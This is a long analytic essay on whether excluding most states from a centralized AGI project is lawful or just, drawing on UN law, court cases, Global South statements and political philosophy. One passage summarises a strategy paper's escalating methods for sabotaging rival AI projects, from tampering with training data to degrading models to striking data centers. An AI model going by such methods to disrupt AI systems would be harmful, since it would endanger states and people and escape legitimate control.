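The definition also suits China's commercial position. American models received about 93% of visits to the major language-model sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%, according to RAND figures that Lean cites. China therefore has a commercial reason to oppose American pressure on customers. It has also been recruiting governments. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended its AI conference in Shanghai in July, as Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records, and Fu invited more states to join the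 Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Pakistan is a founding member, which may have influenced Dar's speech but doesn't make his argument wrong.

Chinese competition gives other states some protection against another American cutoff. But if China reached AGI first, its definition of sovereignty would not oblige it to sell AGI to anyone.

### Disagreements within the Global South

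These governments want different things from foreign suppliers. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, much of which an American company could provide. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. He presumably hopes to attract American companies, since they lead the industry. India wants models of its own, so a reliable offer of cheap access might satisfy Bangladesh but not India.

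In his speech, Milei also objected to centralization for a reason unrelated to colonialism. He argued that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". A government-led AGI project would be an extreme case. The UN convention that Erdoğan wants might be another, so the two presidents are unlikely to ally against such a project.

Civil society groups often distrust their own governments as well as foreign companies. The two networks want a global moratorium on the sale and use of AI for remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Governments, including those in the South, are the main buyers of these systems. The networks also want communities to have rights over the use and reuse of their data, whereas the South Centre treats data as a "sovereign resource", which would apparently put the state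 in charge. A government could then sell its citizens' records to a foreign developer on favorable terms without asking the citizens.

EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's Geneva statement, but Uruguay, which read the statement out, referred to human rights law when it spoke for itself. The omission may therefore reflect what more than 130 governments could agree on rather than what each believes. Raman Jit Singh Chima argued in a keynote to governments in Geneva that digital cooperation had succeeded when governments worked with civil society, companies and technical experts. APC (2026), a network of internet rights groups, published the keynote.

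A bargain between an AGI project and governments might do little for the people those governments rule. For example, a regime could accept surveillance tools as its share of the benefits, which would leave its people worse off.

### Whether the objections apply to AGI

These speakers were mostly not talking about AGI, as a defender of centralization could point out. Neither the G77 nor the South Centre mentioned AGI or superintelligence in Geneva, and both described AI as first and foremost a development issue. EJIL: Talk! notes that participants said very little about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace or security. It would be a mistake to read the G77's wish to "develop" AI as a demand to train AGI, or its silence about AGI as consent to a ban.

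The demand for a say carries over best to AGI, because Mottley's reason for it, that AI affects every state, becomes stronger as the possible effects grow. Dar's warning about gatekeeping applies almost unchanged, since he was already talking about limits on frontier AI.

If a single project had the only AGI, the complaint about dependence would become more serious and the proposed remedies would work less well. A fund that helped Malawi run a small model in Chichewa would be useful, but Malawi would still depend on the project for anything that only AGI could do.

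The complaints about labor and minerals apply less well to a centralized AGI project. AGI could by definition do the work of the people who now label training data, so they might lose that work altogether rather than be underpaid for it. The project would still need minerals for its data centers, but miners deserve decent wages whether the buyer is making AGI or electric cars. Better terms for miners would settle their complaint without giving any excluded state a part in building AGI.

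China's definition of sovereignty, the right to choose between suppliers, would be the least useful if there were only one supplier.

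## Does international law protect a state's freedom to build AGI?

International law leaves a state free to build AGI but does not require other states to help. No treaty in force bans AGI, and a state may generally do whatever no rule forbids. By the same principle, other states may withhold their chips and models. India's foreign minister was therefore largely correct in law when he claimed that each nation may develop its own models, although this freedom may be of very little use to a state that cannot make advanced chips. International law protects excluded states much better against bombing and sabotage than against export controls.

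### The freedom to build

The basic rules are in the United Nations Charter, which binds nearly every state. Article 2(1) bases the organization on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in essentially domestic matters, which plausibly include a national research program, but makes an exception for enforcement by the Security Council. None of these articles mentions technology, so an excluded state would want a case that applies them to something similar to AGI development.

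The best candidate for a precedent is *Nicaragua v. United States*. In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. The International Court of Justice (1986) ruled that these acts broke the rules against force and intervention. The judges voted 12 to 3 on intervention, according to the court's summary of the case.

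The United States had also complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively. The Court declined to consider whether it was, because international law limits a state's weapons only by rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". If states may arm themselves without limit until they agree to one, it is hard to see how a ban on AGI, which would have many civilian uses, could bind states that have not accepted it. The Court said the principle held for all states without exception, at a time when several states had large nuclear arsenals. This weakens a possible objection from defenders of centralization, that the judges had tanks and helicopters in mind rather than a technology that could endanger everyone.

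Under the same judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, intervention is unlawful when one state uses coercion to interfere in a matter that another may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Developing AI at home seems to be an economic choice that a state may make freely, at least if the AI is unlikely to harm anyone abroad, so most disputes would be about whether the interference was coercive.

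Self-determination adds less protection than its wording suggests. Article 1(2) of the UN Charter makes it a basis for friendly relations. Article 1 of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) gives all peoples the right to "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The United States never ratified that covenant, but it did ratify the companion covenant on civil and political rights, which has the same Article 1. An excluded people could argue that it can't freely pursue its development while foreigners decide which technologies it may invent. But "development" doesn't refer to any particular technology. A cap on training runs that applied to every country would hardly deny any of them self-determination, but one that exempted a few powers would be easier to attack.

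The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (resolution 1514, 1960) offers a more specific argument. Its third paragraph states that a lack of political, economic or educational preparedness must never be a pretext for delaying independence. Colonial powers had often claimed that their subjects were not ready to govern themselves, and an excluded state might see a parallel if Washington called it unready for AGI. The analogy is imperfect because a badly governed new state mostly harmed its own people, while the worry about a badly run AGI program is that it would harm everyone else.

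Resolution 1803, the UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), recognizes peoples' right to control their natural wealth. It passed by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Congo can rely on it to set terms for its cobalt, but it doesn't cover AI models, which are not natural resources. The preamble is more relevant to an offer of benefits in return for not building AGI, because the Assembly wrote there that economic and technical assistance must not carry conditions that conflict with the recipient's interests.

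UN General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, but they can be evidence of customary law, which arises when states follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. The judges in *Nicaragua* treated resolution 2625, the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), as such evidence. They pointed out that the United States had dismissed an earlier declaration on intervention as a statement of political intention, but had made no such reservation about this one.

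### Treaties among other states

Suppose the United States, China and their partners signed a treaty banning everyone else from training AGI. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 adds that an obligation binds a non-party only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. If Brazil had not accepted the ban, it could therefore train AGI without breaking the treaty, even if every other state had signed. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention but treats much of it as customary law.

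In practice, Brazil would be less free than this suggests. It would have no legal duty to follow the ban, but the members could agree to sell it nothing, leaving it without chips. The ban might also eventually become customary law if nearly all states followed it and came to regard it as binding. A state that had objected consistently from the start would probably remain exempt, so excluded states have a reason to object early and publicly. India could later cite its foreign minister's speech to the General Assembly as such an objection.

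The powers might instead press Brazil to sign. Under Article 52, reprinted by AALCO, a legal advisory body of Asian and African governments, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter. At the Vienna conference, a group of developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled on a separate declaration (United Nations, 1969). It condemns military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, if the pressure violates sovereign equality and freedom of consent. But it doesn't specify when pressure violates those principles, and it doesn't make the resulting treaty void. Brazil would therefore probably be bound by a treaty it signed because Washington threatened to cut off AI exports, whereas a threat of airstrikes would make the treaty void.

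This creates a problem for one of the more detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Article XII of its draft treaty allows "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. According to the accompanying notes, spelling this out improves deterrence by making incentives clear, and written conditions may prevent misuse. But a state that joined out of fear of those strikes could later cite the same clause as evidence of coercion. Its argument would depend on whether the threatened strikes were unlawful, which they probably would be against a state that had not yet joined. A state that joined because it feared superintelligence itself could not make this argument.

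### Duties that limit the freedom

A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the classic case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. An earlier arbitration between the United States and Canada applied a similar principle to fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farms in Washington State. A state that let a developer train a dangerous model without proper safeguards might break the same duty if the model caused serious damage abroad.

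This is a duty to take care, so it supports testing and security requirements better than it supports a complete ban. The duty also applies to the centralized project. If nobody can build AGI with acceptable safety, the United States has no more right to try than Brazil, and if careful developers can, Brazil could ask for the chance to show that it is careful. The project's defenders would have to argue that the project can meet a standard that other states cannot. That argument may hold against a state with weak computer security, but it is harder to make against France.

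*Corfu Channel* also weighs against enforcing the duty unilaterally. After the explosions, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court found that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was in the wrong. It warned that a right of intervention would be "reserved for the most powerful States", a passage the judges in *Nicaragua* quoted with approval. By the same reasoning, evidence that an AI program is reckless does not entitle a rival to shut it down.

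The only established way to impose a ban on a state that objects is through the United Nations Security Council. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council can determine that something threatens the peace. It can then order economic measures under Article 41 or military action under Article 42, and Article 25 commits all members to carry out its decisions. This power is consistent with the rule in *Nicaragua* that limits on a state's weapons bind it only if it has accepted them, since every member accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN.

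Resolution 1540 of 2004 is the usual precedent for a general ban. The Security Council decided that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace, and required every state to adopt laws that keep them from terrorists and other non-state actors. Because the resolution bound every state without responding to any one country's conduct, some governments complained that 15 states were legislating for the world. Pakistan, then an elected member, shared this concern but voted in favor. A similar resolution could require every state to stop private companies from training models above a certain size. However, resolution 1540 does not stop governments from building weapons themselves, so it only partly supports a ban on state AGI programs.

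North Korea is a closer precedent for that. In 2006, after it had left the NPT and tested a nuclear bomb, the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons. The order was legally binding, but North Korea kept the weapons.

The main weakness of this route is the veto. A Council decision on such matters needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States could therefore block a ban that applied to its own project. A ban that protected the project from competitors would also face vetoes, since China, Russia and France are outside MacAskill's founding group. They might agree if the ban exempted them too, but there would then be several AGI programs rather than one. States outside the Council would have little influence. Under Article 31, they may join the discussion if their interests are specially affected, but they may not vote.

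### Lawful and unlawful ways to keep a state out

The legality of exclusion depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Probable legal position | Main exception or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or model access | Lawful | A trade treaty may promise otherwise |
| Penalizing foreign companies that supply the state | Disputed | The case is better if the goods contain the penalizing state's technology |
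| Secretly spoiling a training run | Probably unlawful intervention | Governments disagree about what counts as coercion |
| Destroying equipment by cyberattack | Probably an unlawful use of force | Self-defense or Security Council authorization |
| Bombing a data center | Unlawful use of force | Self-defense or Security Council authorization |

The *Nicaragua* case is the main authority on withholding aid and trade. Besides supporting the contras, the United States had stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a complete trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures together amounted to intervention. The International Court of Justice disagreed, and added that a state may stop trading with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it to continue.

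A treaty did require continued trade in that case. Either country could end their treaty of friendship and commerce only with a year's notice, but the United States imposed the embargo on the day it gave notice. The Court found that the embargo breached the treaty. It also rejected the American defense that the embargo was necessary for essential security interests, because the treaty did not let the United States decide that question for itself.

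Most states could challenge limits on chip exports under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which generally prohibits restrictions on exports of goods. But its security exception covers certain measures that a state "considers necessary", including some that concern military supplies or international emergencies. The United States maintains that no tribunal may second-guess its judgment of what is necessary. Lutnick's order of June 2026 concerned access to software rather than goods, so it would have been even harder for a foreign government to challenge under the agreement.

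Excluded states could cite Resolution 2625, which forbids economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights". MacAskill's plan seems to fit that description, because a state that continued to train frontier models would lose all AI-related trade until it stopped. However, the United States also wanted its embargo to change Nicaragua's policies, and the Court still found no unlawful intervention. The judges ruled only on the measures before them. An economy that ran on foreign AI might suffer much more from a sudden cutoff than Nicaragua did from losing sugar sales, and a future court could decide that such a cutoff was coercive.

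Penalties on third parties are harder to defend. The United States can refuse to sell American chips to Brazil. If it also fined a Malaysian company for selling Brazil chips with no American content, it would be regulating trade between two other countries. The European Union objects to some sanctions of this kind and since 1996 has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws. Washington could more easily defend a threat to stop buying from the Malaysian company, since it may choose its own trading partners, and the company might find that threat as hard to resist as a fine.

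*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable rival AI projects that threaten to give one country a monopoly on power. The methods it describes begin with espionage, which no general rule of international law forbids. A state might then tamper with training data or quietly degrade a model. If that failed, it could attack a data center's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally the data center itself.

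Many governments judge a cyberattack by its effects, so one that wrecked a power plant would count as force, much as a missile strike would. Secretly degrading a model is a harder case, because the victim may not know that anything has happened, and it is odd to say that a government was coerced into a decision it never noticed making. Britain's attorney general supported a broader view in 2022, under which coercion includes depriving a state of control over matters it may decide freely. This seems the better view, because otherwise a saboteur could escape the rule by acting in secret.

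Withholding could become harder to distinguish from sabotage if exporters built remote off switches into chips. Using a switch that the buyer had agreed to would resemble ending a service, while using one that the exporter had hidden would look more like sabotage.

Bombing a data center is the clearest violation. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. The International Court of Justice left open whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack. It held that any response must be necessary and proportionate, and that a state may use force to defend another only if the other state has suffered an armed attack and asked for help. The United States could not, for example, bomb a Brazilian data center on Argentina's behalf because Argentina might be in danger. The Court also refused to accept the protection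 of human rights as a justification for mining ports, so a good motive would not be enough. Whether the danger from AGI could be so extreme that force would be morally justified is a separate question.

The nearest precedent is from 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed was part of a weapons program. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. It also recognized the right of all states to develop technological and nuclear programs for peaceful purposes, which is about as close as it has come to endorsing a state's freedom to build AGI. States have not always acted accordingly. In June 2025 the United States itself bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and it could veto any condemnation by the Council.

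A treaty like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* could not make strikes on outsiders lawful. Outsiders would not have consented to it, and the UN Charter prevails where a treaty conflicts with obligations under it. To justify a strike, the treaty's supporters would need Security Council authorization or a convincing argument that an attack was imminent.

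### The right to share in scientific progress

Article 15 of the economic and social covenant recognizes everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". This is the best legal basis for claiming a share of AGI's benefits. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of independent experts that monitors the covenant, interprets the article in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). The committee argues that states should share the benefits of science internationally, particularly with developing countries, and that research results should be affordable there. It also says that AI could greatly increase productivity but worsen inequality.

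An excluded state would have trouble using this right to demand AGI. The right belongs to individuals, the committee's interpretations are influential but not binding, and states need only realize the covenant's rights progressively, within their available resources. The covenant doesn't determine how much computing time Kenya, for example, should receive. The United States is also not a party to it. The other eight founders in MacAskill's plan are, so Kenya could more easily press Germany or Japan to use its influence inside the project. The committee's position that states keep their human rights obligations when they vote in international organizations supports this approach.

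The committee also reads Article 15 as a right to participate in science, not merely to receive its products. It does so partly because the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights use verbs that mean "participate" where the English version says "share" in scientific advancement. In the committee's reading, the right includes participation in decisions about the direction of science, which gives some support to excluded states' claim to a say in AGI development.

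This reading could make it awkward for a government to promise not to develop AGI. If Indonesia agreed to ban AGI research, it would restrict its own scientists, and the committee wants strict justification for any limit on what researchers may study. A limit must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare and be the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. A cap on very large training runs would probably pass that test more easily than a ban on studying AGI, because scientists could continue most of their work.

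### The four claims in law

International law leaves a state free to build AGI but does not require other states to help it. This favors the states that least need the law. China can make many of its own chips, so it only has to prevent others from attacking its data centers. Nigeria has the same freedom, but an exporter can lawfully make it useless by refusing to sell it chips. Either state could give up the freedom by treaty or lose it through a Security Council decision, though China could veto that decision.

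The law does not support a claim to a vote in somebody else's AGI project, but there is a stronger case for a right to information and consultation. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorizing two pulp mills on a river they share, although it did not order the working mill to close. That duty came from a treaty about the river. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission proposed similar duties for hazardous activities in general, but governments have never turned its draft into a treaty. The draft also covers only harm through physical consequences, so it might not apply to an AI that attacked foreign banks over the internet. Brazil could still reasonably argue that the people running a project that might endanger Brazilians should tell it about the risks and listen to its objections.

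The claim to a share has some legal support, but not enough to make it enforceable. States that have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights should cooperate so that poorer countries benefit from science, but they have a great deal of discretion over how they do so. The state that would lead the project has not ratified the covenant.

The claim to security has the firmest basis, because the UN Charter forbids the use or threat of force. But the Charter does not forbid a state from becoming powerful enough to disarm all others, so it gives no protection against domination without force or threats. Enforcement is also weak. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and after losing, it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance with the judgment.

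*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes a technical supplement to such legal promises. American developers would write respect for other states' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty. This could reassure Pakistan more than the Charter does, if Pakistan could verify that the systems behaved that way and that Washington could not secretly change the specifications.

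## Why might exclusion wrong a people even if it gains materially?

Suppose that Ghana agrees not to train frontier models and in return gets cheap remote access to an American-led project's AGI. Its economy doubles in about a decade. Hospitals use the AGI to diagnose patients, schools to teach, and the finance ministry to draft budgets. The project can withdraw or alter the service at any time, but it never has. Ghana has little to complain about under international law, since nobody has used or threatened force, but the arrangement could still be unjust.

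It isn't obvious that the project wrongs anyone here, because Ghanaians are better off than they would be without AGI. Colonialism raises a similar puzzle. Most people think colonial rule would have been wrong even if the colonizers had governed well, but it is hard to explain why. According to *Neo-Kantian theories of self-determination* (2016), Kant's own theory of the state can't easily explain what is wrong with colonialism that respects people's rights. The main explanations appeal to domination, self-rule and equal standing. Each needs some adjusting because Ghana isn't a colony in this example.

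### Non-domination

Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *What Is Republicanism?* (geopolitique.eu, 2024) that the Romans thought such a slave was unfree simply because he had a master, even one who never interfered. A citizen was free because the law protected his most important choices from other people's power.

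Republican theorists have long applied the same idea to states. Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory* quotes the historian Quentin Skinner, who holds that a free state can act on its citizens' will because it doesn't depend on anyone else's. Pettit's "law of peoples" says that everyone should belong to a free people, and that free peoples should not be open to domination by each other or by global bodies. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni have extended this ideal to a globalized economy, in which companies and markets can also have power over a state.

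Applied to Ghana, the argument goes:

1. A people is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere at will in its most important choices, even if they never use it.
2. The project has that power over Ghana, because it could withdraw or alter a service on which Ghana's hospitals and government depend.
3. Therefore Ghana is unfree, however rich it becomes.

A defender of the project could reply that withdrawing a service isn't interference, just as a shop doesn't interfere with its customers by closing. But the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) argues in *Self-determination as non-domination* that a people can lack self-determination even if outsiders stay out of its affairs, which is all the usual concept requires. A strong neighbor can dominate a weak one without interfering, by setting the conditions under which the weak one has to act. Her example is the United States,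 which rarely meddles in Mexico's internal processes but greatly narrows the Mexican government's options.

The project could change Ghana's tax policy without making a threat or taking any other action. A finance minister who wants to tax American companies might remember that Ghana's hospitals run on the project's AI, worry about how Washington would react, and drop the idea.

Critics of Pettit complain that he recognizes domination only where an identifiable agent is responsible, and so overlooks the effects of the world economy as a whole. This omission matters less for centralized AGI, because a single organization would control it.

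Making the service cheaper would not solve the problem, because the project would keep its power. A contract that an independent court could enforce would help, as would a second supplier or a copy of the model that Ghana could run itself. None of these requires Ghana to build AGI, so the argument supports the claim to security much better than the claim to build. Young would also give Ghana a say. In her view, peoples whose actions affect each other should settle their conflicts in a joint body where they have equal status, and weak ones should get enough support to take part properly.

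This way of thinking has a history in Ghana. Adom Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) describes how anticolonial leaders, including Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, feared that independence alone would leave new states open to domination through trade and aid. So they also tried to change the international order, first through regional federations and later through new rules for the world economy. Neither effort got very far, which suggests that a good argument is not enough to secure non-domination.

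### Collective self-rule

A people might also have an interest in running its own affairs, whether or not anyone else has power over it. Margalit and Raz's *National Self-Determination* (1990) gives an influential but cautious defense of this idea. It focuses on "encompassing groups", such as nations, whose culture shapes most of their members' lives and whose members see belonging as an important part of who they are. Self-government lets such a group determine its own social and economic environment. But Margalit and Raz think self-government is valuable only as a means, when it helps the group prosper and its members keep their self-respect. Economic decline or cultural decay resulting from self-government would count against it.

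This argument is not much help to a Ghana that is getting richer. Ghana could still object if the AGI damaged its culture, for example by teaching a foreign curriculum in every school, but not merely because foreigners own the AGI. Margalit and Raz also explicitly set aside poorer countries' complaint that economic domination violates self-determination, although they think their conclusions bear on it.

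The political theorist Anna Stilz defends a stronger view in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015). She distinguishes people's interests as "takers" of institutions, who benefit from them, from their interests as "makers", who create them together. To support the distinction, she imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote as a Parisian. Libyans would have had good government and democracy, but Stilz thinks the annexation would still have wronged them. A joint referendum in France and Libya would not have helped, because the French majority could have carried it and Libya would have had no separate say.

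Stilz concludes that a state's right to rule depends partly on whether most of its citizens willingly affirm their cooperation with each other. For Ghana, this suggests the following argument:

1. People have an interest in making their main institutions together, as well as in having good ones.
2. If a foreign AGI does much of the work of governing Ghana, its owner makes some of those institutions.
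3. Therefore the arrangement sets back an interest of Ghanaians, even if it improves their institutions.

How far premise 2 is true depends on how Ghana uses the AGI. A hospital that diagnoses malaria with foreign software is no less Ghanaian than one that uses a German microscope. But if judges came to rely on the AGI to interpret the law, the project's members would have some influence over Ghanaian law that no Ghanaian had agreed to give them, because under MacAskill's plan their votes would help set the AGI's values.

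Another difficulty is that Ghanaians might not mind. Stilz quotes a remark attributed to Einstein, that allegiance to a government is a business matter, rather like dealing with a life insurance company. She replies that most people are not like Einstein and would protest if a well-meaning foreign power annexed their country. That is plausible for annexation, but it is less clear that people would protest about who owns their AI, since few protest about who owns their phone's operating system.

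Stilz also thinks a political relationship that began unjustly can become acceptable. The United States annexed Hawaii after American planters overthrew its queen, but Stilz thinks Hawaiians' later vote for statehood removed the case for restoring independence. If Ghanaians debated the AGI arrangement openly and kept voting to renew it, it could become one of their own projects. They would have a much stronger complaint if their president secretly signed an agreement that could not be undone.

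The Libyan case also shows the limits of a vote inside the project. If the project gave every person on Earth an equal vote, Ghanaians would have less than half a percent of the total. That would be fairer than having no vote, but it would not be self-rule. To govern themselves, Ghanaians would need to be able to make some decisions alone, such as whether Ghana's courts may use the AGI.

### Equal standing

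Exclusion might also be an insult. Philosophers have developed this idea mostly for individuals who have no vote in their own country. As Stilz recounts, Jeremy Waldron, Charles Beitz and Thomas Christiano each argue, in slightly different ways, that disenfranchising people marks them as inferior or suggests that their interests count for less. Margalit and Raz provide a way to extend this to peoples, because they argue that individuals' self-respect suffers when others hold their group in contempt. Putting the two together gives this argument:

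1. People's self-respect depends partly on how others regard the groups they belong to.
2. An order that permanently reserves the main decisions about AGI to certain peoples treats the judgment of all others as less important.
3. Therefore it injures members of the excluded peoples, whatever they gain from it.

Not every exclusion is an insult. Hospitals let only surgeons operate, and few people feel slighted, because the rule has a good reason and anyone may train as a surgeon. Margalit and Raz distinguish belonging from achievement. Someone is Ghanaian by belonging to a group, not by accomplishing anything. If the project admitted any state that met a published standard of computer security, exclusion would reflect what a state had done. MacAskill instead chose the founders of his project for their alliance with the United States or their place in the chip supply chain, and Ghana can't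 readily acquire either.

MacAskill himself calls the membership unjust, and he doesn't claim that Ghanaians are unfit to take part. This makes their exclusion less insulting than colonial rule, which usually came with a theory of racial superiority. The option for later members to buy equity also matters. A lower rank that lasts ten years, with a fixed date for review, is easier to accept than one with no end, but the review might come too late to matter if the early decisions about AGI are irreversible.

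The argument supports a people's claim to a say in decisions that affect it, but doesn't show that a people needs its own AGI to be equal. Other peoples would injure Ghanaians by deciding matters that affect them as though Ghanaians' views didn't count. But a country can lack the prestige of building AGI without being injured, just as, Margalit and Raz point out, an American moon landing may increase the world's admiration for the United States without benefiting individual Americans.

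### The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans hold that persons, not states, have ultimate moral claims. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that a state's right to independence rests on the interests of its people, and criticized treating states as persons with rights of their own. A cosmopolitan could therefore ask which Ghanaian the project has harmed. If the AGI halved child mortality, parents would hardly want to give it up for the sake of their government's independence.

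This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a state's dignity matters for its own sake, but the arguments above don't depend on that view. Dominating Ghana's government limits what its citizens can do together, and the interests in self-rule and self-respect belong to individuals. Margalit and Raz agree that a group's interests matter only because of their value to individuals, and infer that, other things being equal, the interests of larger groups matter more. Cosmopolitans should therefore be uneasy about a project whose founders represent less than a tenth of humanity. They might also support a claim to a much larger share than any government has yet sought, since Beitz himself went on to argue for large transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

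Comparing Ghana only with a Ghana that has no AGI is also misleading, because the project could offer the same service under a contract that it could not break at will. Ghanaians would then be just as rich and more secure, so the benefits of the service don't justify the project's power to cut them off. The project may need to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but that would only justify a power to withdraw it for stated safety reasons that Ghana could challenge, not an unlimited power like the one Lutnick used in June 2026.

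The cosmopolitan is right that people may reasonably accept some loss of self-rule for a large enough gain in health or income. But they could still complain if they lost more self-rule than the gain required.

Some cosmopolitans would go further and give a vote to everyone a decision affects. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz raises problems for this idea and for proposals to redraw political boundaries based on it. One worry is that nearly every large decision affects nearly everyone to some extent. Young makes the more modest proposal that a people could demand negotiations over another's actions when it expects those actions to harm it. This would give Ghana a hearing on the deployment of AGI, but not on everything the project does.

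### Rulers who oppress their people

Ghana is a convenient example because it is a democracy. When the president of Turkmenistan, a dictatorship, demands respect for national self-determination, it is fair to wonder whether he speaks for his people. Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people have a valid claim not to be dominated. In the interview *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Stilz similarly makes the right to rule conditional on protecting citizens' fundamental rights, including security and subsistence.

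*The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit on this point. It argues that whoever dominates a state, whether or not that state is representative, also dominates its people in their "constitutive power", roughly their power to establish and remake their political order. This seems right in the case of AGI. If the project could shut down Turkmenistan's economy at will, Turkmens would be subject to the project as well as to their dictator, and the project would have the same power over any democratic government that replaced him.

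But a people's claim against foreign domination doesn't give its dictator a right to everything he asks for. The claim to build AGI is the hardest to defend, since he could use it to make his rule permanent. The claim to a share of the benefits is stronger if they reach the people, for instance through hospitals. Young also rejects the idea that self-determination lets a government dominate its own citizens. She would allow outsiders to intervene to prevent this, but only after a process in which the peoples concerned take part. The project could not decide on its own that a government was oppressive and cut off its access.

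The autocracy objection does not apply to many of the states a centralized project would exclude. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Ghana all hold competitive elections, and India alone has about 1.45 billion people, nearly twice as many as MacAskill's nine founding countries combined.

### Is dependence on AGI different from ordinary trade?

Every country depends on others. Most import their medicines, fuel or aircraft, and almost all import their advanced chips. If every such dependence is domination, the word isn't very useful, and Ghana has no special complaint about depending on other countries for AGI.

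An importer can usually protect itself by buying elsewhere or keeping a stock. Ghana can store several weeks' worth of fuel, and an aircraft keeps flying after its maker stops taking orders. Remote access to a model can end in an evening, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers, and if only one project had AGI, there would be no other supplier. Countries would also depend on AGI for more things than they do on fuel or aircraft, and a country that relied on it for long enough might no longer have the doctors and accountants to manage without it.

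Dependence on another country's AGI would differ only in degree from existing kinds of dependence. Ghana's banks already depend on the American dollar, and the US government can cut a bank off from it, which can seriously affect the rest of the economy. The comparison makes the complaint about AGI less novel but hardly weaker, because many governments resent their dependence on the dollar for much the same reason.

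Dependence on AGI may also differ in kind from dependence on imported fuel in two ways. First, exporters normally need their customers, which restrains them. A project with AGI would still want Ghana's gold and cocoa, but it wouldn't need Ghanaian programmers or engineers, and it could become so rich that losing the Ghanaian market would hardly matter. Second, a fuel supplier can't influence what its customers think. If Ghana's ministers relied on an AGI for advice, its owner could alter that advice to favor its own companies, and unlike a cutoff, the change might go unnoticed in Accra.

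These concerns depend on how Ghana gets access to AGI. If it had several competing suppliers, or a capable open-weight model it could run and inspect on its own computers, using foreign AGI would be much more like ordinary trade. Having even two suppliers would let officials compare answers, though it would not by itself protect Ghana against biased advice.

### What a project would owe outsiders without making them members

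Even if Ghana could never be a member of the project, the project might owe it more than good service. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They consider an institution legitimate, even if it isn't fully just, when it has a right to make rules and others have reason to follow those rules, or at least not obstruct them, even when they doubt a particular rule is wise.

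MacAskill's project would fall under this standard because its ban on AI-related trade with states that keep training frontier models is a penalty for breaking a rule. A purely national project that only sold access to its AGI would not obviously fall under it.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights, though not every such state has to consent. They would not give tyrannies a veto. They also don't think consent is enough, since a weak democracy may join the WTO only because staying out would be so costly. The founders of MacAskill's project are all democracies, but its rules would also apply to India, Brazil and Indonesia. If all three refused consent, it would be hard to call the project legitimate by this standard.

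They add three substantive tests. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide significantly better. And it must have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its declared goals and procedures. As an example of poor integrity, they cite research showing that the IMF in the 1990s was more lenient toward borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. An AGI project would also lack integrity if it punished Pakistan for a secret training run but ignored one in Israel.

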